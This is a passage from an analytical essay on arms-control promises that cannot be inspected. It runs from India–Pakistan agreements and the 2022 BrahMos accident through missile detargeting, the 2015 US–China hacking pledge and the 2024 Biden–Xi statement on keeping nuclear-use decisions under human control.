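The fighting of May 2025 tested the main promise. India struck Pakistani air bases, including one near the Kirana Hills, where many people believe Pakistan stores nuclear weapons. Rumours spread that India had hit the suspected store. An Indian air marshal denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said that no nuclear facility in Pakistan had leaked radiation. No public evidence shows that either side attacked a site on the lists. But both also had strong reasons for restraint apart from the agreement, since fallout could drift back across the border and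 an attack on a reactor might bring a nuclear reply. The agreement probably helps most by making clear which places each side regards as nuclear sites.

In October 2005 India and Pakistan also agreed to give each other at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests, so that a launch doesn't surprise the other side's radar operators. They keep test sites and landing areas away from the border. Each side can detect a launch the other didn't announce, which makes the promise to give notice easier to check than most. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, argue that modest, clearly defined bilateral agreements like this have proved durable, and want more states to adopt them.

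In February 2007 India and Pakistan signed an agreement on nuclear accidents that resembles the US–Soviet one of 1971. If an accident with a nuclear weapon could spread fallout across the border or create a risk of nuclear war, the government responsible must tell the other immediately. The two countries also have hotlines between their foreign ministries and between the generals who direct military operations.

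### The missile of March 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile during maintenance. It crossed into Pakistan at about 40,000 feet, an altitude airliners use, and came down near the town of Mian Channu in Punjab. The flight lasted about seven minutes, roughly half of them over Pakistan. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody.

India did not use a hotline to warn Pakistan. Pakistan's military tracked the missile and announced the incident the next day. India acknowledged it only on 11 March, when it blamed a technical malfunction and called the incident "deeply regrettable". An Indian inquiry later found that officers had not followed procedure, and the air force dismissed three of them. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation, which India did not accept.

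None of the agreements clearly required India to do more. The 2005 agreement covers tests of ballistic missiles, but India had launched a cruise missile by accident. The 2007 agreement covers accidents with nuclear weapons, and India describes the BrahMos as a conventional weapon, although Pakistani officers watching their radar could not tell what it carried. The negotiators had written narrow definitions so that both governments could accept them.

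A wider definition might not have helped. India could have used the hotlines for any purpose, and it had two days to do so. Perhaps the officers at the base did not report the mistake quickly enough, or their superiors did not want to admit it before they understood it. The missile landed within minutes, so even a prompt call might have come after Pakistan had to judge whether an attack had begun. Pakistan's restraint mattered more that evening. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Pakistani military had prepared to fire a similar missile in return but held back because something about the flight seemed wrong. Like Petrov's five missiles, a single missile made little sense as an opening attack.

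The hotline between the generals did work on 10 May 2025, when Pakistan's director of military operations telephoned his Indian counterpart and they agreed to stop firing. By then both governments wanted to end the fighting. In 2022 the hotline could have helped only if the side that had made the mistake chose to volunteer embarrassing news.

### A proposal for autonomous systems

Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the aircraft experiments, and Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). It would adapt the 1972 rules to drones and robotic vessels that make some decisions themselves. They worry about contested waters such as the South China Sea, where a naval officer can follow an instruction like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start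 a war". But a program follows the rules it has even when they no longer suit the situation, and its operators may not foresee what it will do.

The agreement would set rules for how autonomous craft behave near other countries' forces. It could also include a hotline, regular consultation between the armed forces, and notice of deployments in disputed areas. Horowitz and Scharre suggest marking autonomous craft with paint, lights or radio signals, and keeping them out of some areas.

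Some of the 1972 rules would transfer more easily than others.

| Rule of 1972 | Could autonomous craft follow it? | Could the other side see a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Stay clear of ships and formations | Yes, if programmers turn "well clear" into a distance | Yes, by eye or radar |
| Do not simulate attacks | Partly, because programmers must define which movements look like an attack | Yes, although the purpose may be unclear |
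| Use agreed signals | Yes, with lights and radio broadcasts | Yes |
| Give notice of dangerous activities | Yes, because staff on shore would send it | Yes |
| Approach with caution and prudence | Only as far as programmers can describe caution in advance | Sometimes, usually after the event |
| Review incidents every year | Yes, because officers would still meet | Not applicable |

The rule on distance would need the most work. The Americans refused fixed distances in 1972 and left distance to the captain's judgement. A programmer has to give an autonomous craft some number or formula, and if two countries choose different ones, each may think the other's craft is behaving aggressively. An agreement for autonomous craft would probably have to include the figures that the 1972 agreement left out.

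Direct communication between captains, another part of the 1972 system, would be harder to replace. In the Black Sea in 1988, the captains could tell each other what they were about to do, but a crew that meets an autonomous vessel may have nobody to ask. Shugart proposes common radio frequencies on which crewed ships could reach uncrewed ones, but that helps only if an operator is listening or the software can answer sensibly. Software might, however, make the annual review more effective. If officers agree that a manoeuvre is dangerous, one update can stop a whole fleet of drones from making it, whereas an admiral has to persuade each captain.

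### What an observer can see of a drone's software

Horowitz and Scharre see a great advantage in rules on behaviour, because other countries can watch what an autonomous system does even if they cannot inspect its program. Shugart lists in more detail what an observer can check: a drone's position, speed, lights, markings and radio broadcasts, whether it behaves properly in routine encounters and, for some types, whether it carries weapons. The observer cannot readily tell whether a person is steering it remotely, who controls it, or what its software would do under attack.

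Suppose two identical robotic boats turn away whenever a foreign ship comes within 500 metres. An operator on shore steers one, and a program steers the other. A foreign captain who has met both boats a hundred times knows how they behave in ordinary conditions, but doesn't know which is autonomous or what either would do if it lost its radio link or came under fire. The owner could also change the program overnight. A country can therefore observe whether another has kept a rule so far, but it learns little about the rare situation in which a mistake would be most dangerous.

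A government could announce how its craft will respond. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a promise that an autonomous ship will fire only if fired upon. If every country did the same, nobody would have a reason to shoot first. But others could verify such a promise only by attacking the ship, and a government in a crisis might want them to doubt it. Shugart warns that an adversary may deliberately provoke an uncrewed craft to learn how it reacts, so a craft that follows its rules too predictably would reveal them. Markings are also hard to trust, because a country can paint whatever it likes on a drone. Lawfare argues more generally that lying is easier when a technology gives little evidence of what its owner intends.

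The rules would not prevent deliberate attacks either. In March 2023 a Russian military aircraft harassed and then struck an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed. Shugart thinks no confidence-building measure would have prevented this. Hitting a drone kills nobody, so a government may hit one as a warning when it would not risk hitting a crewed aircraft. He accepts that both sides might drop the rules in a severe crisis for that reason, and he would let either side suspend most of them at any time.

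The proposal has interested researchers more than governments. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether such an agreement is feasible. One participant in the resulting workshop thought people had spent more hours on the question that day than in all the time before. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* has since proposed the idea again. In China, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the army, called in 2020 for confidence-building measures with the United States on military AI and cited the 1972 agreement as an example.

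Shugart proposes that the United States first make a unilateral declaration and then amend its existing memoranda with China. He also wants both countries to promise never to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed ships, aircraft or submarines, the only rule that neither could suspend. Yet according to his own list, an observer could not readily tell whether a drone was carrying a nuclear weapon.

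## Promises that could not be inspected: missile aiming and commercial hacking

A missile's target is a set of numbers in its guidance computer, which no satellite or passing ship can read. The United States and Russia made a promise about those numbers in 1994. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to hack into companies to steal commercial secrets. Under the 1972 rules for ships, each crew could see what the other did, but these later promises covered things that governments do out of sight, as a promise about AI in nuclear command would.

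### The missile order of 1994

On 14 January 1994, US President Bill Clinton and Russian President Boris Yeltsin announced that they would "direct the detargeting" of the strategic missiles under their commands. The *Moscow Declaration* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1994) set a deadline of 30 May, after which the missiles "will not be targeted". It did not explain what either side would do to its missiles or how the other could check. The promise took the form of an instruction from each president to his own forces.

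The American changes varied with the age of the missile. An official quoted in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Official* (1994) explained that the newer Peacekeeper and Trident D-5 would carry no targets. The older Minuteman III's guidance computer cannot run without a target, so the Air Force gave it one in the open ocean. The Defense Department (1994) announced on 31 May that all 500 Minuteman IIIs were now targeted at the sea. In The Moscow Times' *Nukes Without Targets*, Vladimir Kozin, a Russian Foreign Ministry official writing in a personal capacity, said that the chosen areas were far from shipping lines and fishing zones, and that Russia would remove the flight programs from all its strategic missiles.

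Blair (1997), in *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting*, told a congressional subcommittee that Russia had done less than that. Its forces had put the missiles on a "zero flight plan" but left the wartime targets in their memory. A single order from Moscow, sent over a computer network, could restore those targets in ten seconds. Blair thought the Americans could re-aim their missiles just as fast, while the White House official had said it would take minutes.

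The ten seconds needed to re-aim a missile are too few to matter. According to Blair, Russia's procedures for launch on warning took 15 minutes, including three or four for the leaders' decision, so re-aiming would use about 1% of the time. In January 1995, nearly eight months after the detargeting deadline, a Norwegian scientific rocket set off an alarm in Russia, which led to an emergency conference with Yeltsin and the activation of the briefcases that Russian leaders use to authorise a launch. The detargeting order was in force but gave Yeltsin no extra time to think.

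Defenders of the agreement had a better argument about accidents. A missile launched without an order should come down in the sea and not on a city. Blair accepted this for American missiles launched by mistake. But he said a Russian missile launched by accident would automatically switch back to its main wartime target, which might be Chicago or a missile silo in Montana. If he was right, the agreement made Russians somewhat safer without making Americans any safer. Blair also said that no one knew for sure what Russia had changed, because the agreement provided no way to check.

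### Why neither side checked

Reporters in Moscow asked the White House official whether the Russians had objected to verification. "The issue didn't really come up," he answered. The Pentagon's spokeswoman, Kathleen DeLaski, conceded in May that nobody could "actively" verify the change. To prove that a missile had no target, a government would have to let its rival examine the guidance computer, which might expose its war plans. Even then, the proof would be valid only until the inspector left, since an officer could reload the targets within minutes.

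Kozin thought checking was difficult but possible. He described tamper-proof electronic tags on each missile's computer, which the other side could read by satellite link. These might work for missiles in silos or on trucks, but he admitted they would hardly work on a submerged submarine. The 1994 agreement included no such system, and according to The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting*, neither side let outside observers confirm the new settings.

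A visit to the other side's command post would not necessarily have helped. In 1997 General Eugene Habiger, then head of US Strategic Command, toured Russian missile bases and met the commander of Russia's rocket forces, who showed him a computer page that was supposed to list the location of every nuclear weapon in the command. Habiger could not read Russian. "He told me what was on there," he recalled in the Defense Department's *DoD News Briefing* (1997), and Habiger believed him, as one senior officer to another. Even a visitor who read Russian could not have tested whether the data on the display were true. An inspector could at least confirm the warheads' locations by going to look, but targeting data exist only in the computers.

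### What the order was worth

Critics called the agreement symbolic, and DeLaski also described detargeting as "an important symbolic point" about a strengthening partnership. Russian commanders said their readiness had not suffered. A promise that requires no sacrifice from the armed forces is weak evidence of what they would do in a crisis.

The promise to detarget missiles was still some evidence of better relations, and the negotiations were probably more valuable than the change in missile settings they produced. The White House official called it "astonishing" that officers from the two defence ministries had explained to each other in detail how they would detarget their missiles. The same working group was discussing advance notice of exercises and lower levels of readiness, which would have been easier for an outsider to observe.

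In May 1997 Yeltsin surprised NATO leaders in Paris by announcing that Russia would take the warheads off missiles aimed at their countries. His aides quickly corrected this to a promise not to aim missiles at them, as the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997) recounts. Removing the warheads would have been a serious concession, because inspectors can look for a missing warhead and crews need far longer to put warheads back than to reload target data. Under the corrected promise, Russia could aim the missiles at NATO countries again before anyone noticed.

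The symbolic pledge not to aim missiles at each other has also outlasted the partnership it stood for. The *Joint Statement by the United Nations Security Council Permanent Members*, issued on 3 January 2022, reaffirmed that none of the five nuclear-weapon states' nuclear weapons were targeted at each other or at any other state. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, and President Vladimir Putin soon ordered his nuclear forces onto a special alert. Other governments could not tell whether Russia's part of the statement was still true, or whether it had been true in January.

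### The same promise with China

The Clinton administration tried and failed to get a similar agreement with China in 1997. Erlanger (1998) reports in *U.S. Seeks Pact With China on Targeting Missiles* that China would accept one only if both countries also promised not to use nuclear weapons first. China and Russia had made both promises in a 1994 joint statement, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

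American officials had long rejected no-first-use promises as essentially meaningless and unverifiable. The same objection applied to the detargeting promise they were asking for, so it cannot have been their main reason. A senior official gave Erlanger a better reason when he said that the United States had allies in Asia who relied on its nuclear protection. Japan could not have verified a no-first-use promise either, but hearing one might have made it doubt that protection. An unverifiable promise may therefore still harm the country that makes it if third countries would act on it. No third country would have acted on a detargeting promise in this way, which helps explain why the Americans found it so easy to offer.

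China dropped its condition the following year. On 27 June 1998, in Beijing, Clinton and President Jiang Zemin announced that their countries would not target the strategic nuclear weapons under their control at each other. The White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998) covers the agreement in a single sentence. At the news conference, recorded in the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Remarks Prior to Discussions With President Jiang Zemin of China in Beijing* (1998), Jiang said the agreement showed that the two countries were "partners, not adversaries", and he repeated China's no-first-use pledge. Clinton said the American position on first use had not changed. He also hoped the agreement would be a useful counterweight to India's and Pakistan's nuclear tests that spring.

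The United States did not have to do anything to keep this promise. A Pentagon spokesman said in the Defense Department's *DoD News Briefing* (1998) that American missiles had pointed at no country since 1994. He did not know whether the two sides had worked out the details. China appeared to have more to change, because about 13 of its missiles were aimed at American targets, according to a CIA estimate that Erlanger cites.

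Clinton claimed that detargeting would "completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental launch. That was wrong, because changing a missile's target affects only where it lands. J. Michael Waller, a critic of the administration, observed in *No nukes pointed this way?* (1998) that Clinton had assured Americans for years that no nuclear missiles were aimed at them, and had then asked China to stop aiming its missiles at American cities. Blair had also criticized the Russian agreement, which he thought had created a widespread impression that the immediate threat was over. The main danger of a promise without inspection is that people who believe it have less reason to press for slower and costlier measures that would reduce the risk, such as storing warheads away from their missiles.

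### The hacking pledge of 2015

All large states spy on each other, and the United States has never offered to stop. It objected specifically to Chinese government hackers stealing designs and business plans to benefit Chinese companies. In 2013 the American security firm Mandiant traced a large campaign of such thefts to a unit of the Chinese army, and in 2014 American prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers. By the summer of 2015, President Barack Obama's administration was preparing sanctions.

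That September, during a state visit to Washington, Xi agreed with Obama that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", as quoted in SC Media's *China cyber incursions drop, but more focused, report*. The pledge applied to theft meant to give companies a commercial advantage, not to spying for national security. It required little change from the United States, which maintained that it did not steal for its companies anyway.

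The wording also made breaches hard to prove. A government can deny that it "knowingly" supported a hacker. The pledge allows stealing a chip design for a weapons laboratory but forbids stealing the same design for a phone manufacturer, and an investigator may show that files left a network for China without ever learning who used them.

Still, unlike the aiming of a missile, hacking leaves traces with its victims. The most cited measurement comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), by FireEye, which had bought Mandiant. It covers 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and June 2016 by 72 groups that FireEye suspected of being based in China. Of these, 182 hit American targets and 80 hit targets in 25 other countries, according to The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline* (2016).

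FireEye counted more than 70 active break-ins in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. A little under half of the decline had therefore happened by July 2015, two months before the pledge. Lawfare reports fewer than ten a month from the autumn of 2015 onwards, so most of the remaining decline came within a few months before or after the signing.

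Observers drew different conclusions from these figures. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters report, quotes security executives and government advisers as saying that China "appears to be abiding" by its promise. According to The Diplomat's summary, FireEye itself concluded that the pledge had had only a small effect. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye observed 13 groups still breaking into company networks, including those of semiconductor firms and an American healthcare company. FireEye could see these break-ins but not their purpose, so they don't prove that China broke its promise.

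FireEye's count also drew heavily on cases its own investigators handled, and it included only intrusions that somebody had found. Companies often discover an intruder months after the break-in, so the figure for May 2016, in a report published that June, was almost certainly too low. This delay can't explain the whole decline, because it began two years earlier.

### Why the intrusions fell

The threat of punishment is one explanation for the drop. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* reports that Kevin Mandia, the founder of Mandiant and by then head of FireEye, credited the embarrassment of the 2013 report and the charges against the five officers. It also says the drop was steepest in the summer before the agreement, when Chinese officials had the strongest reason to fear sanctions. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that some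 in the Obama administration saw the fall as proof that their approach had worked.

Changes inside China may also explain the decline in hacking. FireEye pointed to Xi's military reforms, which brought scattered hacking units under central control, and to his wider drive to tighten discipline. Officers who had stolen secrets for private clients, or just to show results, would have had to stop even without Xi's promise to Obama. The decline began in mid-2014, before the pledge, so this explanation fits the timing better. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) quotes a FireEye analyst, Will Glass, who thought China was not "packing up and going home" but reconsidering how to use hacking for its national goals.

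These explanations can both be true. A leader who wants to rein in his own hackers may welcome a foreign agreement as a reason to do it, and he might issue the order before he signs. In that case, the decline in the summer of 2015 was partly an effect of the coming pledge. The monthly counts cannot separate the pledge's effect from that of fear of sanctions, because the pledge and the threat came at the same time.

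The hackers may also have got better at hiding. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two men who they said had worked with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. According to the indictment, the men's group began a campaign around 2014 of breaking into companies that run computer networks for other firms and using them to enter the clients' systems, and continued it after the pledge. If so, the campaign was under way while FireEye's count was falling almost to zero. Part of the decline may then have been a shift from easily detected army units to more careful intelligence officers, although the break-ins FireEye did record make it unlikely that this explains all of it.

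### The pledge as a basis for accusation

American officials began to say openly in 2018 that China was breaking the agreement. In March the US Trade Representative listed continued hacking of companies among the reasons for new tariffs on Chinese goods. In November a senior official of the National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The Justice Department presented the thefts behind the December charges as a violation of China's promise. Britain, Australia and other allies also condemned the thefts, while China denied all the accusations.

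The accusations came during a trade war, when the American government was looking for grievances, and no neutral body existed to judge them. But the 2015 pledge let the Americans quote Xi's own commitment, when previously they had been complaining about conduct that no agreement between the two countries clearly prohibited. Other countries could quote it too, because the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, had endorsed nearly the same rule in November 2015.

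Public accusations did not stop the hacking, and American prosecutors brought further cases in 2020 and 2021, including one over an alleged campaign to steal research on infectious diseases. They could bring these cases because investigators had found intruders' code and stolen files on the victims' computers. American officials have never had comparable evidence to accuse Russia or China of breaking the detargeting agreements, because aiming a missile at Chicago again would leave no trace there.

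## The Biden–Xi statement of November 2024

On 16 November 2024 in Lima, Peru, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a one-sentence promise about human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no joint document, and each government published the sentence in its own account of the meeting. As with the detargeting pledges, neither side can check whether the other keeps the promise. The United States had made a broader promise in 2022 and had spent much of the time since looking for other governments to join it.

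### The broader promise of 2022

In July 2022, just before a conference in New York on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, the United Kingdom and the United States (the three Western nuclear-weapon states) submitted a working paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022). The paper does not mention AI, but in it the three governments promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. It lists practices they thought a responsible nuclear power should follow, and it condemns Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

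That October, the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) repeated the American part of the promise. The pledge to keep a human "in the loop" comes at the end of a passage on accidental and unauthorised launches, and that passage doesn't mention AI either. The pledge covers decisions to start and to stop using nuclear weapons.

The State Department linked the three-country promise to AI in February 2023 by including it in a nonbinding declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which any state could endorse. By November, 45 other countries had endorsed the declaration, but the nuclear sentence was gone. According to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023), American officials removed it so that it would not become "a stumbling block". Bonnie Jenkins, the department's senior arms control official, said that many governments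 had welcomed the sentence but that the subject needed much more discussion. She did not name the governments that had objected.

### A deal reported a year too early

China never joined that declaration, but in November 2023 it briefly seemed about to go further. Four days before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that they were "poised to pledge a ban" on AI in autonomous weapons such as drones and in the control of nuclear warheads. *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, by Patrick, Magnier and Wang, relied on two unnamed sources.

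Specialists doubted the story at once. Bill Bishop, who writes a newsletter on Chinese politics, said he would be "shocked" by a pledge. He had heard only of a possible working group on AI, which China also wanted as a place to complain about American technology controls (Bishop, 2023, *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations*). Breaking Defense reported no sign that either country would accept a binding restriction, and noted that American law arguably prevents a president from making one without Congress.

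Bishop was right. At Woodside the presidents agreed only that their experts would meet to discuss the risks of AI, and Asia Times found no sign in the later statements that a joint declaration was near. But the newspaper's sources were partly right about the subject. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American research institute, said before the summit that the White House wanted to discuss limits on AI in nuclear command with China. The sources may have mistaken a topic the Americans hoped to discuss for something the two sides had settled.

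### Geneva, May 2024

On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, told reporters, "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI," according to Fox News' *State Department wants China, Russia to declare AI won't control nuclear weapons*. He said the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia. Torode (2024), in *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI*, adds that Dean thought such a statement would be especially welcome from all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The Chinese defence ministry did not immediately respond.

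Twelve days later, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first talks on AI. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists American officials from the White House and the departments of State and Commerce. It lists Chinese officials from the foreign ministry, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office and agencies in charge of science, industry, economic planning and the internet. Neither list includes a defence ministry or a military command, so the talks were unlikely to produce anything detailed about nuclear command.

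The choice of delegation leaders suggests that the two governments wanted different things from the meeting. Both Americans in charge specialised in emerging technology, as Karman Lucero pointed out in an August 2024 article for Project Syndicate, which describes the American approach as focused on concrete risks. Yang Tao, the foreign ministry official responsible for relations with North America, led the Chinese side, according to Geopolitechs' *China's readout* (2024). The two sides reached no agreement. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reports that the Americans complained about China's "misuse of AI" and the Chinese about American "restrictions and pressure".

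In September 2024, China declined to endorse a summit text in Seoul that contained a line on human control over nuclear weapons, but two months later in Lima, Xi agreed to a statement with Biden that included such a line.

### One sentence in several versions

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) states that the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This statement appears between two broader ones, in which the leaders affirm the need to address the risks of AI and improve its safety, and stress the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

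The Chinese government published two English versions the next morning. Its main account, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), words the nuclear sentence almost identically, except that the presidents "stressed" the need instead of affirming it. It omits the risks of AI and the sentence on military AI. Less than four hours later, a ministry spokesperson issued a shorter summary, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes both points and uses "affirmed". The versions match so closely that negotiators must have agreed on the wording beforehand, and the Chinese government evidently accepted all of it. But it gave the nuclear sentence more prominence by leaving the sentence on military AI out of its main account.

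In the Chinese-language report by Han and Yang for the state news agency Xinhua, a single sentence says the presidents agreed that AI should benefit everyone and that the decision to use nuclear weapons should remain under human control. A Chinese reader therefore sees the promise as one item in a passage on governing AI. A short English report, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), goes further and uses the phrase "instead of AI" to describe human control.

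Xinhua added those last words. In the governments' own English accounts, the sentence on nuclear weapons does not contain the term AI, although the sentences around it do. Read literally, the promise applies to any machine. A fully automatic version of Perimeter, like the one Soviet officials considered and rejected, would break it even if it used simple rules rather than machine learning.

Two other wording choices weaken the promise. "Maintain" implies that both countries already have human control, so neither has to change anything. "Affirmed the need" expresses an opinion the presidents shared, not a commitment by either of them. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, nonetheless called the statement an agreement when he spoke to reporters in Lima.

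### What the sentence covers

The Lima sentence covers only one step in nuclear command, the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under it, AI could still identify an attack and recommend a response before a person decides, and software could transmit the order and even fire the missiles afterwards.

The Lima sentence does not specify which human must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it would allow a president or a party commission to delegate that power to an officer in a bunker. It also does not specify when the human must decide. Lowther and McGiffin, who proposed an American "dead hand" in 2019, wanted leaders to choose the response years ahead and a machine to determine whether an attack had occurred. A government with such a system could claim that people had made the decision. The wording does not rule out that claim, though most readers would think it absurd.

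American domestic rules cover more of the nuclear decision process than the Biden–Xi statement does. On 24 October 2024, three weeks before the Lima meeting, Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI. The framework published with it forbids agencies to use AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions. This restates the 2022 promise as a prohibition on AI use. American negotiators therefore already had the broader wording when they accepted the narrower one.

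Congress added its own text that December, in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, which mainly concerns what happens after the president decides to use nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) describes the policy as "requiring positive human action in executing decisions by the president" to use them. According to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws, the use of AI should also not undermine nuclear safeguards, the functioning of the weapons or the checks that an order is genuine.

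| Step | Lima statement | Promise of 2022 | Section 1638 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting and assessing an attack | Not covered | Human involvement in "critical" actions | Not named |
| Advising the leader | Not covered | Human involvement in "critical" actions | Not named |
| Deciding on nuclear use | Human control | Assumes that a human decides | Assumes that the president decides |
| Confirming and sending the order | Not covered | Human involvement in "critical" actions | AI should not undermine the checks on orders |
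| Launching | Not covered | Human involvement in "critical" actions | Positive human action |

Only the 2022 promise, of the three, clearly covers warning and advice, which account for most of the realistic uses of AI. But its three sponsors never explained which actions are "critical", and an officer who just glances at a screen arguably meets the requirement for human involvement.

Of the American rules, section 1638 is the most secure, because a law stays in force until Congress changes it. But it has little force of its own, because it carries no penalty and its heading, as AGORA gives it, begins "Sense of Congress", a label Congress normally uses for opinions rather than orders. As of February 2026, the Trump administration had not explicitly withdrawn the 2022 promise. The memorandum is less secure, because Biden issued it under a 2023 executive order on AI that Trump revoked on his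 first day back in office in January 2025. Days later, Trump ordered a review of everything officials had done under that order. As of late 2026, it is unclear whether agencies still have to follow the memorandum's nuclear clause.

### Why China held back

The Chinese government has not explained why it waited. When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan how China's position had changed, he said, "You'd have to go to them on it." Any account of China's motives is therefore an inference from its policies and outside scholars' observations.

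China has promised since its first nuclear test, in October 1964, never to use nuclear weapons first. It regards this as the most important promise and has long pressed others to make it. In July 2024 it proposed a treaty committing the five nuclear-weapon states not to use nuclear weapons first against each other. The United States had rejected such a policy in its 2022 review, which concluded that no-first-use would create "an unacceptable level of risk" because rivals could do enormous damage to America and its allies with non-nuclear weapons. Chinese officials may well have wondered why they should endorse an American idea about who decides on nuclear use while the United States reserved the right to use nuclear weapons first.

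In earlier talks, China at first refused to promise detargeting unless both countries also renounced the first use of nuclear weapons. No such condition appears in the published accounts of the Lima meeting.

China can also argue that its no-first-use pledge gives it less need of the promise to keep nuclear decisions under human control. A state that fires only after it has been hit does not need a machine to decide within minutes. But China is building early warning systems, and if it adopted a launch-on-warning policy, which its no-first-use pledge allows, its leaders would have as little time to decide as American leaders.

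Secrecy is another likely reason. China had about 500 warheads in early 2024, compared with 3,708 in the American stockpile, according to estimates cited by RSIS (2024). A country with the smaller force has more to fear from a surprise attack, and it protects itself partly by keeping its enemy unsure where its weapons are and how its leaders would order their use. Talks about human control can easily lead to questions about command posts and procedures. Chinese officials could also expect the Americans to ask about the growth of China's stockpile from 350 warheads in 2021.

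China also distrusted the Americans who were asking for the commitment. Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that China often resists promises of "responsible" conduct because it considers the word politically charged. He thought China was mainly trying to counterbalance American efforts to set the rules for military AI. The United States was also restricting sales of advanced chips to China, partly to slow its military use of AI, so Chinese officials could easily see an American proposal for joint restraint on AI as another attempt to hold China back. In July 2024, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

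### Why it agreed in Lima

The simplest explanation is that China gave up nothing by agreeing. Its Central Military Commission does not want to share control of nuclear weapons with anyone, let alone a computer program. This must be part of the reason, but it was equally true at Woodside and in Seoul, so it can't explain why China agreed when it did.

Zhao's account of China's aims in the Geneva talks suggests a further motive. He told the South China Morning Post (2024) that China hoped to gain insight and influence through international discussions of AI, and to show itself as a responsible power. The Lima statement served that last aim better than an agreement in Seoul would have. In Seoul, China would have been signing a text that American allies had drafted, while in Lima Xi stood beside Biden as an equal, which is how he demanded the United States treat China at the same meeting.

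The wording had probably become easier to accept as well. Dean had asked in May for a statement similar to the Western one, which extends to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, but the Lima sentence includes neither word. A promise covering warning and advice would have applied to systems that China is still building, and might have led to questions about them. Neither government has disclosed who proposed the shorter version.

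Timing may also have mattered. Donald Trump had won the presidential election eleven days earlier, and both governments said that one aim of the meeting was a smooth transition. Xi could give Biden a modest success at their last summit and present China to the next administration as willing to keep talking. He complained about the chip export controls, but Sullivan said that Biden defended them, and the United States announced no relief in return.

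These explanations are compatible, and the evidence is too thin to rank them with much confidence. The shorter wording and the approaching change of president have the advantage that, unlike the other factors, they were new.

### A cheap promise or a first step

Reporters in Lima asked Sullivan how imminent the danger was. He replied that he did not believe anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). "You need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there," he said. He worried that in the longer term, two countries with large nuclear forces and advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field.

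This is an admission that the presidents chose the subject because it was easy. Joe Wang, a former White House official, had made the same point a year earlier, telling Breaking Defense that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" on it. Critics can add that a promise prevents nothing if nobody intends to do what it forbids. It does not reduce the dangers of AI used for warning or advice, and it may reassure people who would otherwise ask about them, much as Clinton's claims about detargeting did.

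Supporters can answer that an easy promise would not have taken the Americans more than a year to get. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) calls the agreement a big victory for Biden after months of reported Chinese resistance. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) notes that China had never made such a statement. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* describes the agreement as the one notable development in an American readout that otherwise largely repeated the previous year's.

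The delay shows that agreeing to the statement was politically difficult for China, but no public evidence suggests that China gave up any military plan or system to make it. The critics therefore have the stronger case on whether the Lima statement made nuclear war less likely. Still, the year of refusals makes the eventual agreement more informative about whether the two governments can discuss nuclear risks at all.

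The promise may also have some effect inside each government, because an officer who proposed an automatic launch system would now be asking for something his own president had publicly ruled out. American officials cited Xi's pledge on commercial hacking when they accused China of breaking its word, and either side could cite the Lima sentence in the same way. A violation would be harder to prove than hacking, where the victims could produce evidence, because a foreign government would probably never learn that a machine had replaced a person in a Chinese or American bunker.

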